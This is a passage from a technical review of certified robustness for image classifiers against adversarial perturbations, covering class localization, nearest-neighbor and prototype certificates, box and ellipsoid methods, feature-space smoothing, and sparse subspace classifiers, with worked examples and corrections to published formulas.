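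These volumes depend on artificial images. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless the class has more than n images. At 96 by 96 pixels, n is 27,648, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For VegSeed, they made 100 variants of each photograph. They describe this as a numerical device and do not treat the variants as a faithful sample of the class.

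The device may exaggerate the trend. When the number of images barely exceeds the number of dimensions, the box is too thin in its narrowest directions, even for data with no structure. For independent Gaussian data, going from 3,072 to 27,648 dimensions with 30,000 samples would raise λ by about 0.4. VegSeed's λ rose by 2.1, so most of the rise probably comes from something else, such as the similarity of neighboring pixels in a sharp photograph. But 100 variants of one photograph are not independent, so the small sample could account for more than 0.4 of the rise.

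A box around a whole collection is small too. For all VegSeed classes together, λ rises from 0.43 to 2.31. Much of the localization is therefore shared by the classes and does not help tell them apart. The class boxes shrink somewhat faster than the common box, but the study did not measure the separation between classes, which it describes as intractable for real images.

The volumes show that the maximum-density bound implies little for such data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express the bound in terms of the mean squared change per pixel value, γ = ε²/n. If a class fits into a box with a given λ, the bound can be informative only when πγ exceeds roughly λ. For VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels, this means a γ of about 0.25, an average change of half of each pixel's full range. Successful attacks typically need a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

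They next attacked trained networks at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input, for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they found the γ at which the attack made it misclassify 90% of the images it had labeled correctly. The figures below give this γ for the most robust network at each size, with the corresponding Euclidean length, √(nγ).

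| Collection | γ at 64 × 64 | γ at 400 × 400 | Length at 64 × 64 | Length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The classes became more localized as resolution rose, but attacks still became easier, by a factor of 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and over 20 for ResynthDB. "Easier" here means that the attack needs a smaller change per pixel, which is the sensible measure for comparing images of different sizes. The total length of the change increased in all three collections, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 by which the images grew.

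Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label followed the same pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that in high dimensions, an adversary who chooses the wrong label needs to move the input only slightly farther than one who accepts any wrong label. If every label occupies at least 1% of the cube, an extra length of about 1.2 is enough in any dimension. The proof requires a bounded density, so their own volume measurements undermine it for photographs. In the experiments, aiming for a label multiplied the required γ by 3.8 on VegSeed at the smallest size and by 2.3 at the largest. The factor fell from 3.6 to 2.6 on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at the largest size, 3.9, than at the smallest.

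They leave open whether the trend with resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. The averaging argument of Shafahi and colleagues largely settles this. One can average each block of 4 by 4 pixels in a 256 by 256 photograph and give the result to the most robust VegSeed network for 64 by 64 pixels. Averaging cannot increase γ, so the combination is about as hard to fool as the small network, apart from slight differences between methods of shrinking an image. It tolerates a γ of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, nine times as much as the best network trained directly on the larger photographs. It loses some accuracy on unaltered images, because the small networks were typically less accurate. Still, robust classifiers do not become scarcer as resolution rises, so the decline in robustness must come from the networks or from how they were trained.

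The study's adversarial training may have contributed, since it used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If the step size is a Euclidean length, as is usual for this attack, no network trained on changes longer than 2, and at 400 by 400 pixels a change of length 2 has a γ 39 times smaller than at 64 by 64. Architecture may also matter. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities (2025)* uses concentration of measure to show that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, before any training. Why training fails to find a robust classifier that the data allow is a separate question from whether one exists.

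## Assigning an input to the nearest region of a class

The existence theorem for strongly localized data uses a classifier built from regions that contain most of each class, and several practical methods take the same approach. They describe the region where each class lies and assign an input to the class whose region is nearest. If d₁ is the distance to the nearest region and d₂ is the distance to the nearest region of any other class, no change to the input smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/2 can alter the assigned label.

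This certificate needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for any distance, including Euclidean length, the largest change to a single pixel value, and the number of altered pixels.

### Separation in image datasets

The simplest description of a class is the set of its training images. Nearest-neighbor classification uses this description and gives each input the label of its nearest training image. This is robust only if images of different classes lie far apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this separation in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

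| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figure of 0.094 for SVHN excludes three of its 73,257 training images, namely two copies of one image with different labels and another image that is mostly noise. The analysis also excludes three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

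Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if images of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that assigning each image to the nearest class is then perfectly accurate, and that no change smaller than r alters the result. Each image is at distance d₁ = 0 from its own class and d₂ ≥ 2r from the nearest other class, so (d₂ − d₁)/2 is at least r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

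The theorem requires the distance to the whole class, including images that nobody has taken, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if close pairs exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets, so they still expect high robust accuracy on those sets.

That argument is weak in high dimensions, because a sample can be well separated even when no robust classifier exists for the distribution it came from. In the 500-dimensional sphere experiment described earlier, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If every point above the equator is a cat and every point below it is a dog, the sampled cats and dogs are at least 1.25 apart. But the classes touch at the equator, and a typical point lies only about 0.045 from that boundary.

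Even when classes are separated, nearest-neighbor classification is accurate only if the training images of each class lie close to the new images of that class. If a new photograph of a dog is 0.25 from the nearest training cat and 0.4 from the nearest training dog, the classifier labels it a cat.

### How many training images nearest neighbor needs

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) states both requirements, that points with different labels must be far apart and that test points must be close to training points. To enforce separation, its method deletes as few training points as possible until no two points within a chosen distance have different labels. The paper also proves that a vote among the k nearest neighbors is robust if k is of the order of √(n·N·log N), where n is the ambient dimension and N is the number of training points. For the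 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this expression is about 41,000, but each class has only 5,000 images. The paper describes a k this large as impractical.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how densely the training images must cover each class. They model each class as a manifold of dimension k. Let the classes be at least 2ρ apart, and suppose that every point of a class lies within δ of some training image of that class. Nearest-neighbor classification then withstands all changes up to ε if

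δ ≤ 2(ρ − ε).

The proof shows that after a change of length ε, the input is at most ε + δ from some training image of its own class and at least 2ρ − ε from every other class. The classifier therefore assigns the right label if ε + δ < 2ρ − ε. If the two sides are equal, there may be a tie. For classes 2 apart and changes up to 0.5, it is enough for every point to have a training image of its own class less than 1 away.

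This condition does not involve the ambient dimension. The number of images needed for a given δ depends on the dimension of the manifold and grows exponentially with it. Suppose a class fills a flat 13-dimensional cube with sides of 10δ. A ball of radius δ covers at most about 0.9δ¹³ of the cube's 10¹³δ¹³ volume, so at least 10¹³ training images are necessary. Thirteen was the lowest of the neighbor-based estimates of dimension for CIFAR-10, and diffusion-based methods give much higher estimates even for handwritten digits. Low dimension lets nearest neighbor use far fewer images than covering the whole pixel space would require, but for photographs the number still seems far too large.

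Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest neighbor with a simplified model of adversarial training, a learner that labels every point within ρ of each training image correctly but may do anything elsewhere. This learner needs δ ≤ ρ − ε, half the spacing that nearest neighbor allows. On two flat, parallel classes that are 2 apart, it needs (2/√(1 + ε))ᵏ times as many images as nearest neighbor, or almost 600 times as many for k = 13 and ε = 0.5. This ratio is based only on what correct labels within ρ of the training images guarantee. It may overstate how many images a real network needs, because a real network does not behave arbitrarily between them.

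The experiments support the same conclusion, though. With 450 training points on two parallel planes, nearest neighbor made no errors in any ambient dimension tested. Networks with adversarial training were easy to fool, and the changes needed to fool them became smaller as the ambient dimension grew. Even with 6,498 training points, the networks were less robust than nearest neighbor was with 450.

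The results on MNIST are less clear. When an attack designed to fool an adversarially trained network changed each pixel value by up to 0.5, the network's accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbor labeled 78% of the same altered images correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also attacked nearest neighbor directly, by moving images away from their neighbors in the true class and toward those in other classes. This attack fooled nearest neighbor but not the network. The 78% is therefore only an upper bound on nearest neighbor's robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. However, some of the images that fooled nearest neighbor had begun to look like the digit it predicted, so their original labels may no longer have been correct.

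### A few prototypes per class

A classifier can also compare an input with a few learned examples of each class, called prototypes. This is faster than searching a whole training set, and the certificate can be improved. Consider one prototype per class, with the prototypes a distance D apart. The boundary is the plane midway between them, and the exact distance from the input to that plane is

(d₂² − d₁²)/(2D).

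This equals the usual certificate (d₂ − d₁)/2 multiplied by (d₁ + d₂)/D, a factor that is never below 1. Suppose the prototypes are D = 4 apart, and the input is 1 from the nearer one measured along the line between them and 3 away from that line. Then d₁ is about 3.16 and d₂ about 4.24, so the usual certificate is 0.54, while the distance to the plane is 1.0. In high dimensions, most inputs lie far from the line between the prototypes, so the difference matters.

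When each class has several prototypes, an adversary has to bring the input closer to some wrong prototype than to all the right ones. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives algorithms for computing the smallest such change to the input exactly and for computing lower bounds on its size. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), the resulting classifier had the best certified accuracy on MNIST of any method that does not rely on random sampling, about 6 percentage points above an earlier prototype method at radius 1.58.

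Photographs are harder because the Euclidean distance between their pixels is a poor guide to whether they show similar things. Voráček and Hein therefore also used LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's activations and meant to match human judgments of similarity. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.5% certified accuracy against changes within a fixed LPIPS distance. Converting this guarantee into a radius in pixel space would require a bound on how fast the network's activations can change as the pixels change.

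### Boxes for attacks on a few pixels

The certificate has to measure distance the same way the attack does. No single boundary is best against both attacks limited in Euclidean distance and attacks limited in the largest change to any coordinate. For the concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the boundary midway between them in Euclidean distance is 0.15 from each. A calculation by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell implies that the boundary midway under the largest-change measure comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere.

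Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, consider an adversary who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The natural distance is then the number of pixels that differ. Finding the distance from an image to a complicated region is computationally hard in this measure, so they use boxes. A box sets a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ for each pixel i, and the distance from an image x to the box is the number of pixels outside their limits:

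dist(x, B) = number of pixels i for which xᵢ < aᵢ or xᵢ > bᵢ.

To put the image in the box, every pixel outside the box's limits has to change, and moving each one to its nearest limit is enough. One pass over the pixels therefore gives the exact distance to the box.

The Box-NN classifier stores many labeled boxes and returns the label of the nearest one, where the distance to a box is the number of pixels outside it. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing m pixels changes each distance by at most m, so the label cannot change if m is less than half the gap d₂ − d₁. For example, if an image has 40 pixels outside the nearest box and 67 outside the nearest box with a different label, the gap is 27, and no change to 13 pixels can alter the label.

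Learning the boxes is the difficult part. Pal and colleagues start with boxes around randomly chosen training images, allowing each pixel to vary by 0.1 in either direction, and then adjust the limits to maximize the average certificate. Changing a limit slightly rarely changes the number of pixels that exceed their limits, so gradient descent can't optimize this count directly. During training, they replace it with the total amount by which pixels exceed their limits. They also replace the minimum over boxes with a weighted average, so that each step adjusts many boxes instead of one or two. These approximations don't weaken the guarantee, because the certificate uses the exact counts for the finished boxes.

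They report the median certified radius, the largest number of altered pixels at which at least half of the test images still have a correct label and a certificate. It is 13 for MNIST and 22 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An earlier method, randomized ablation, blanks out random pixels many times and takes a vote. It reached 8 on MNIST, or 10 with a sharper proof, and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. Another earlier method divides the pixels into separate groups and takes one classifier vote from each group, so that one altered pixel affects only one vote. It reached 9 on MNIST, or 12 with a more elaborate vote.

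The lead on MNIST may not hold. The theorem requires the number of altered pixels to be less than half the gap, but the printed formula for certified accuracy also allows exactly half, where two classes could tie and the input could be assigned to the wrong one. If the experiments used that formula, the true median could be 12, which would equal the best earlier result.

Box-NN is also less accurate than some earlier methods when the adversary can change very few pixels. Pal and colleagues say that good boxes are harder to learn for more complicated datasets, and they give no results for color photographs. A box sets a separate range of values for each pixel, so it cannot express, for example, that two neighboring pixels usually have similar values.

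### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid can represent such relations. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, model each class i as a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ. Points of equal density form ellipsoids around the mean that are longer in directions where the class varies more.

Their classifier, ELLIPS, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to the mean in units of the class's own standard deviation in each direction. A displacement of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and as 4 where it is 0.5. With πᵢ for the share of images that belong to class i, the score of the class is

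sᵢ(x) = −(x − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

and the highest score wins. The second term corrects for the size of the ellipsoid, since a wide distribution has a lower density at its center. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis. If the classes really are Gaussian and the parameters are right, it has the lowest possible error rate on unaltered data.

The certificate follows from the fact that the scores are quadratic functions. Let t be the winning class and m the margin between the two highest scores. After a change δ, the lead of t over another class i is

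sₜ(x) − sᵢ(x) − 2δᵀvᵢ + δᵀWᵢδ,

where vᵢ = Σₜ⁻¹(x − μₜ) − Σᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) and Wᵢ = Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σₜ⁻¹. Let c be the greatest length of any vᵢ. Let λ be the size of the most negative eigenvalue of any Wᵢ, or zero if none is negative. The lead is then at least m − 2c‖δ‖ − λ‖δ‖², and solving for the point where this reaches zero gives the certified radius

m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

The formula gives the exact distance to the boundary when two equally common classes both have the identity matrix as covariance. The scores are then minus the squared Euclidean distances to the means, apart from a shared constant, so the margin is d₂² − d₁². The quadratic terms cancel, so λ = 0, and c is the distance D between the means. The radius is therefore (d₂² − d₁²)/(2D), which is the distance to the midplane. When the covariances differ, the formula is still valid, but the radius may be too small because the formula assumes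 that the worst direction for the linear term is also the worst for the quadratic term.

The certificate holds for any means and covariances the user enters, even if the data are not Gaussian. Emmanouilidis and colleagues found that, on artificial two-dimensional Gaussian classes, it certified more points than the bound from strong localization did and came close to the accuracy under attack.

They also give conditions for Gaussian classes to be localized, but one of the printed inequalities is reversed. Suppose a share F of the class lies in the ellipsoid of points within Mahalanobis distance r of the mean. Localization allows at most a share δ of the class to lie outside, so the condition should be δ ≥ 1 − F. The theorem has δ ≤ 1 − F because an inequality is reversed between two lines of the proof. In two dimensions with r = 3, about 1.1% of the class lies outside, so the printed condition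 would wrongly accept δ = 0.1% and wrongly reject δ = 5%. The same error appears in their theorem on strong localization, but the certificate does not depend on either theorem.

Another theorem gives the number of samples needed for the radius computed from estimated parameters to be within ε of the radius for the true ones. In d dimensions, the theorem states that this number grows like (d/ε)^(1/4), but the error rate in its proof, (d/n)^(1/4) for n samples, implies d/ε⁴. For d = 128 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 1.28 million samples instead of 6. The discrepancy affects how close the classifier comes to the ideal one, but the certificate for the classifier in use remains valid.

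### Ellipsoids in the features of a pretrained network

Photographs do not form Gaussian classes in pixel space. Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore pass each image through an encoder, a network that turns the image into a shorter list of numbers called features, and apply ELLIPS to those features. They call the combination GENELLIPS. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L near the image, changing the image by a distance r moves its features by at most Lr. A guarantee of radius R in feature space therefore gives a guarantee of radius R/L in pixel space, provided that L is valid throughout the pixel-space ball of that radius.

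In the printed formula, L multiplies only the square root in the denominator, but the proof requires it to multiply the whole denominator. The printed formula therefore overstates the radius whenever L is greater than 1. For m = 8, c = 4, λ = 0 and L = 2, it gives 0.67, while the correct radius is 0.5.

The features will be only approximately Gaussian, and the paper's main theorem bounds how much this can reduce certified accuracy. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which is zero when the true distribution of features equals the fitted one and grows as they differ. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2). One such event is that a random feature vector has a certificate, so certified accuracy on the true distribution is at most √(KL/2) lower than on the fitted mixture.

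A divergence of 0.02 causes a loss of at most 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 causes a loss of at most 50. At 2, the loss could be 100 points, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The divergence can easily reach 2 with many features, because the divergences of independent features add up. For example, if each of 128 independent features had a true standard deviation of 1 and a fitted one of 1.14, the total would be about 2.

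Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class passed Mardia's test, which checks for asymmetry and for tails that are too heavy or too light, but they do not report the divergence for their encoder. A distribution can pass the test and still differ from a Gaussian in other ways, so passing puts no upper limit on the divergence. The proof also counts every point with a certificate, even if its label is wrong. To bound certified accuracy, it would have to compare the joint distributions of features and labels.

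None of this is needed to interpret results on labeled test images, since one can compute the margin and radius for each image directly. In their experiments, Emmanouilidis and colleagues used FARE-4, an existing encoder made by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with adversarial training. CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions. They kept FARE-4 fixed and trained a few extra layers to produce 128 features in which the classes separate and each class varies about equally in all directions. The table compares their reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the best figure in each column among the earlier methods they list.

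| Method | Unaltered images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENELLIPS | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best earlier method listed | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet, GENELLIPS reached 45.7% at radius 1.0 and 31.1% at radius 2.0. DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise, reached 67.0% and 42.2%. Another diffusion method did better than GENELLIPS at radius 1.0, with 54.3%, but slightly worse at radius 2.0, with 29.5%. GENELLIPS took 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 36 and 26 minutes for the diffusion methods and 3.0 minutes for ordinary randomized smoothing.

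The comparison with the state of the art is dated. The earlier methods on CIFAR-10 come from 2019 and 2022, and those on ImageNet from 2020 to 2023. The CIFAR-10 list also omits diffusion methods, although these did best on ImageNet.

More seriously, the encoder's Lipschitz constant is an estimate from CLEVER, which can miss the steepest gradient, so the reported figures are not strictly certified accuracies. If the true constant were twice the estimate for every image, the 40.5% accuracy reported at radius 1.0 would be guaranteed only at radius 0.5.

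### Replacing the estimated constant

Khan and colleagues use the same division by L with prototypes in feature space. During training, they add Gaussian noise to images and penalize the encoder whenever the features move by more than L times the length of the noise. On MNIST, their classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.20, while networks without the penalty failed almost completely. But random noise seldom points in the direction that moves the features most, so a low penalty does not prove that L limits the movement for every change to an image. They therefore describe the robustness as empirical.

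A network can instead have a known Lipschitz constant. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) mostly uses classifiers whose scores come from a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes certificates easy to compute. If the encoder also had a constant of at most 1, the radius in feature space would be valid in pixel space too.

Large pretrained encoders have no such limit, but one can smooth them. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and average the features, each scaled to length 1. Let a be the average cosine of the angle between the noisy features and the clean ones, and let S = (1 + a)/2. They prove that after any change of length ε, the cosine between the averaged features and the original clean features is at least

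2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. As with the vote share in randomized smoothing, S is an average, so random samples can bound it with a stated confidence.

This bound works with a classifier that picks the class prototype at the smallest angle to the input's features. Suppose the clean features are 20 degrees from the nearest prototype and 90 degrees from the next. The label cannot change if the features move by less than 35 degrees, half the difference between those angles, which means their cosine similarity to the clean features stays above 0.82. With a = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the formula guarantees this for input changes of size up to about 0.15. This radius is small, but it does not depend on an estimate of the steepest gradient.

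## Describing an input by subspaces or a few dictionary elements

Nearest-neighbor classification needs a training image close to every image it may have to classify. In the previous section's example, a flat class of 13 dimensions required at least 10¹³ training images. If the class is a linear subspace, 13 linearly independent training images are enough, because every other image in the subspace is a weighted sum of those 13. Pal and colleagues build a certified classifier on this idea in the same 2023 paper as their existence theorems.

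### Weighted sums of training images

In the union-of-subspaces model, each class has its own low-dimensional linear subspace, and its images lie on or very near it. An attacked input is a point on one of these subspaces plus an error. To classify an input x, one tries to write it as a weighted sum of a few of the training images s₁, …, s_M. For example, an image near the subspace for the digit 3 should need only a few training images of 3s.

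Finding the smallest possible number of training images is computationally hard. Pal and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm), which also tends to make most weights zero:

minimize Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2)‖e‖², subject to x = Σcᵢsᵢ + e.

Here e is the part of x that the weighted sum leaves unexplained. A large λ forces a close fit and gives many training images nonzero weights. If λ is small enough, all the weights are zero.

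Classical methods solve a problem like this and choose the class whose training images leave the smallest error. Pal and colleagues work instead with the dual, a second optimization problem with the same optimal value:

maximize ⟨x, d⟩ − ‖d‖²/(2λ), subject to |⟨sᵢ, d⟩| ≤ 1 for every i,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The constraints confine d to a polytope K, a solid with two flat sides for each constraint that matters. Completing the square turns the objective into −‖d − λx‖²/(2λ) plus a constant, so the solution d is the point of K nearest to λx. In other words, the method multiplies the input by λ and projects the result onto K.

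The projected point d lies on some of the flat sides of K. A training image sᵢ is active if d lies on one of the sides that sᵢ defines, which means that ⟨sᵢ, d⟩ is 1 or −1. Only active images can have nonzero weights in the original problem. The classifier returns the most common label among the active images.

### Why the active images stay the same

The certificate is a polyhedron around the input x in which the active images stay the same. Let tᵢ be the active image sᵢ, with its sign reversed if ⟨sᵢ, d⟩ = −1, so that ⟨tᵢ, d⟩ = 1 for every active image. Let F be the part of the surface of K where exactly these constraints are active, and let V be the set of all sums of the tᵢ with nonnegative weights. By the theorem, if λx′ = f + v for some f in F and v in V, then x′ has the same active images as x, and so the same label.

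The proof shows that f is the point of K nearest to λx′. Every z in K satisfies ⟨z, tᵢ⟩ ≤ 1, while ⟨f, tᵢ⟩ = 1, so ⟨z − f, tᵢ⟩ ≤ 0. Since v is a sum of the tᵢ with nonnegative weights, ⟨z − f, v⟩ ≤ 0 as well. Therefore

‖z − λx′‖² = ‖z − f‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨z − f, v⟩ ≥ ‖z − f‖² + ‖v‖²,

and the right-hand side is smallest at z = f. The projection of λx′ is thus f, which lies in F and touches the same sides as before.

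The polyhedron is unbounded in the directions of V, so adding any positive multiple of any tᵢ to the input leaves the label unchanged. For example, if the active images of a handwritten 3 are other 3s with positive signs, an adversary can't change the label by blending in more of them.

### An example in the plane

With two training points, e₁ = (1, 0) from class 1 and e₂ = (0, 1) from class 2, and λ = 2, K is the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The input x = (0.9, 0.1) becomes λx = (1.8, 0.2), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.2), on its right side. Only e₁ is active, so the label is class 1. In the original problem, this solution describes x as 0.4e₁ plus an error of (0.5, 0.1).

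F is the right side of the square without its corners, and V is the ray pointing right. Together they cover all points with d₁ ≥ 1 and |d₂| < 1. Dividing by λ gives the certified region for inputs:

x₁ ≥ 0.5 and |x₂| < 0.5.

The input can move right without limit, for example to (50, 0.1), but a change of 0.4 to the left or upward reaches the edge of the region. At (0.9, 0.5), e₂ becomes active too and the vote is tied. Just past the left edge, no training point is active, so there are no votes. The certified radius is therefore only 0.4 against an adversary who can choose any direction.

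For a general λ, the region is x₁ ≥ 1/λ and |x₂| < 1/λ. This input's radius is largest at λ = 2. No training point is active at λ = 1, and both are active at λ = 10.

The printed lemma about the classifier omits the division by λ. In this example, it would certify the region x₁ ≥ 1 and |x₂| < 1. That region excludes the input itself and includes (1, 0.9), where both training points are active. The theorem about the active set has the correct scaling.

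In high dimensions, finding the largest ball inside the polyhedron requires checking every corner of F, and there can be far too many to check. Pal and colleagues give an exact formula but describe it as impractical. The formula also wrongly treats every side of the region as if it passed through the origin, so for the planar input it gives a radius of −0.1 instead of 0.4.

The paper describes an adversary who can move the input anywhere within ε of any of the subspaces. No classifier could withstand that adversary, who could replace a point on class 1's subspace with one on class 2's. But the proof covers only changes that stay inside the polyhedron.

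### Experiments on MNIST

In their experiments, Pal and colleagues scaled MNIST digits to 32 by 32 pixels and unit length, drew 10,000 training images at random, and set λ = 2. With these settings, an input has active images only if its inner product with some training image is at least one half in absolute value. The active images mostly showed the same digit as the input, and the majority vote was right for about 97% of unaltered test images.

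A polyhedron and a ball are hard to compare because usually neither contains the other, so Pal and colleagues tested whether any changes inside their polyhedron fool a smoothed network. They trained an ordinary convolutional network, applied randomized smoothing to it, and attacked it on 100 test digits. After each of 20 gradient steps, they projected the altered image back onto the polyhedron that their method certifies for that digit.

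The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a length of about 0.06, and its attack accuracy did so at about 0.4. On the usual scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an MNIST digit typically has a length of about 9, so these lengths correspond to roughly 0.5 and 3.6. People could still read most of the attacked digits, though a few had become ambiguous.

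The subspace classifier necessarily kept its accuracy at every length, because the attack never left the region where that classifier's label is constant. The experiment therefore shows that this region contains large changes that fool another classifier, but it does not measure how well the subspace classifier resists attacks that can leave the region. To test this, Pal and colleagues used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, and they show digits on which it succeeded.

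The figure of 0.06 also understates what smoothing can certify. Pal and colleagues estimated each vote share from 100 noisy copies. Even a unanimous vote among 100 copies certifies a radius of at most 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

Pal and colleagues also used the subspace classifier as the base classifier for smoothing, which gives a certified radius in every direction. They explored the combination on 500 digits without tuning either method. The combination is slow because each noisy copy requires solving the optimization problem again. At their average of 11.7 seconds per solve on one processor, the 200 copies of each digit would take 39 minutes, and 100,000 copies would take almost two weeks.

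They describe the combination as having the best of both worlds, but the ball and the polyhedron cannot be joined into a single certificate because they belong to different classifiers. When an input is near the edge of the polyhedron, many of its noisy copies fall outside, so the smoothed classifier may give that input a different label.

### Noisy training images and photographs

Pal and colleagues model the training images as lying exactly on the subspaces, and they name this as a limitation because real images contain noise. Noise in the training images can shrink the certified region or make the label wrong, but it cannot make a certificate false, because the proof does not use this assumption.

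In the planar example, suppose noise moves the training point of class 2 from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8). The constraint |0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂| ≤ 1 then replaces |d₂| ≤ 1, and K becomes a parallelogram instead of a square. The input (0.9, 0.1) still gets label 1, but the upper edge of its certified region drops from x₂ = 0.5 to x₂ = 0.25, and the certified radius falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

Photographs do not lie near linear subspaces in pixel space, so for CIFAR-10 Pal and colleagues applied the method to features from two networks. One set had 384 features from LPIPS, the visual similarity measure, and the other had 128 features that had served as input to a subspace-clustering network. With both sets, the subspace classifier kept its accuracy against perturbations inside its polyhedra, even at lengths where the smoothed classifier had fallen to chance. It was more accurate on the clustering features,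 which lie closer to a union of subspaces, although the LPIPS features match human perception better.

These certificates cover changes to the features. Pal and colleagues leave open whether a small change to the pixels could cause a large change in the features, so the CIFAR-10 results do not guarantee robustness to pixel changes.

### Sparse coding with a learned dictionary

Instead of storing thousands of training images, one can learn a dictionary, a smaller set of vectors D₁, …, D_p of length 1 whose weighted sums describe the data well. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, study a classifier with two stages. An encoder finds the weights z that minimize

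½‖x − Dz‖² + κ·Σ|zᵢ|,

and a linear classifier computes one score per class from these weights. Training adjusts the dictionary and the linear classifier together.

The encoder solves the same ℓ1 problem as the subspace classifier, with dictionary elements in place of training images and κ = 1/λ. The subspace classifier uses only the labels of the active images, but the linear classifier here also depends on the size of the weights, so a certificate has to bound how much the weights can change.

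Let r = x − Dz be the residual, the part of the input that the weighted sum does not reproduce. At the optimum, |⟨Dᵢ, r⟩| equals κ for every element with a nonzero weight and is at most κ for all the others. The difference κ − |⟨Dᵢ, r⟩| measures how far an unused element is from getting a nonzero weight. The encoder gap τ_s is the (s + 1)-th smallest of these p differences. If it is positive, at least p − s elements have a difference of at least τ_s and are therefore unused.

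Suppose that an adversary changes the input by a vector of length at most ν. Sulam and colleagues prove that the weighted sum Dz also moves by at most ν, so ⟨Dᵢ, r⟩ changes by at most 2ν. If τ_s is greater than 2ν, the p − s unused elements therefore stay unused. The attack may still change which of the other s elements are used, but all nonzero weights, before and after the attack, belong to those s elements.

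The projection argument of Pal and colleagues implies that a gap greater than ν is already enough. The residual r is the point nearest to x in the convex region where |⟨Dᵢ, r⟩| ≤ κ for all i. Projecting two points onto a convex region never moves them farther apart, so if x moves by at most ν, the residual does too. In the planar example with κ = 0.5, the residual is (0.5, 0.1), so the gap for e₂ is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The published condition guarantees that e₂ stays unused for changes up to 0.2, but the true limit is 0.4.

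### The certificate

The certificate also requires that the s remaining elements not be too similar. If two dictionary elements were almost identical, a tiny change in the input could shift a large weight from one to the other. The restricted isometry constant η_s measures this similarity, with ‖Dz‖² ≥ (1 − η_s)‖z‖² whenever z has at most s nonzero weights. Since Dz changes by at most ν, the weights change by at most ν/√(1 − η_s).

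Let ρ be the margin between the two highest class scores, and let c be the largest distance between the weight vectors that the linear classifier uses for any two classes. No change of length ν alters the label if

ν ≤ min( τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c ).

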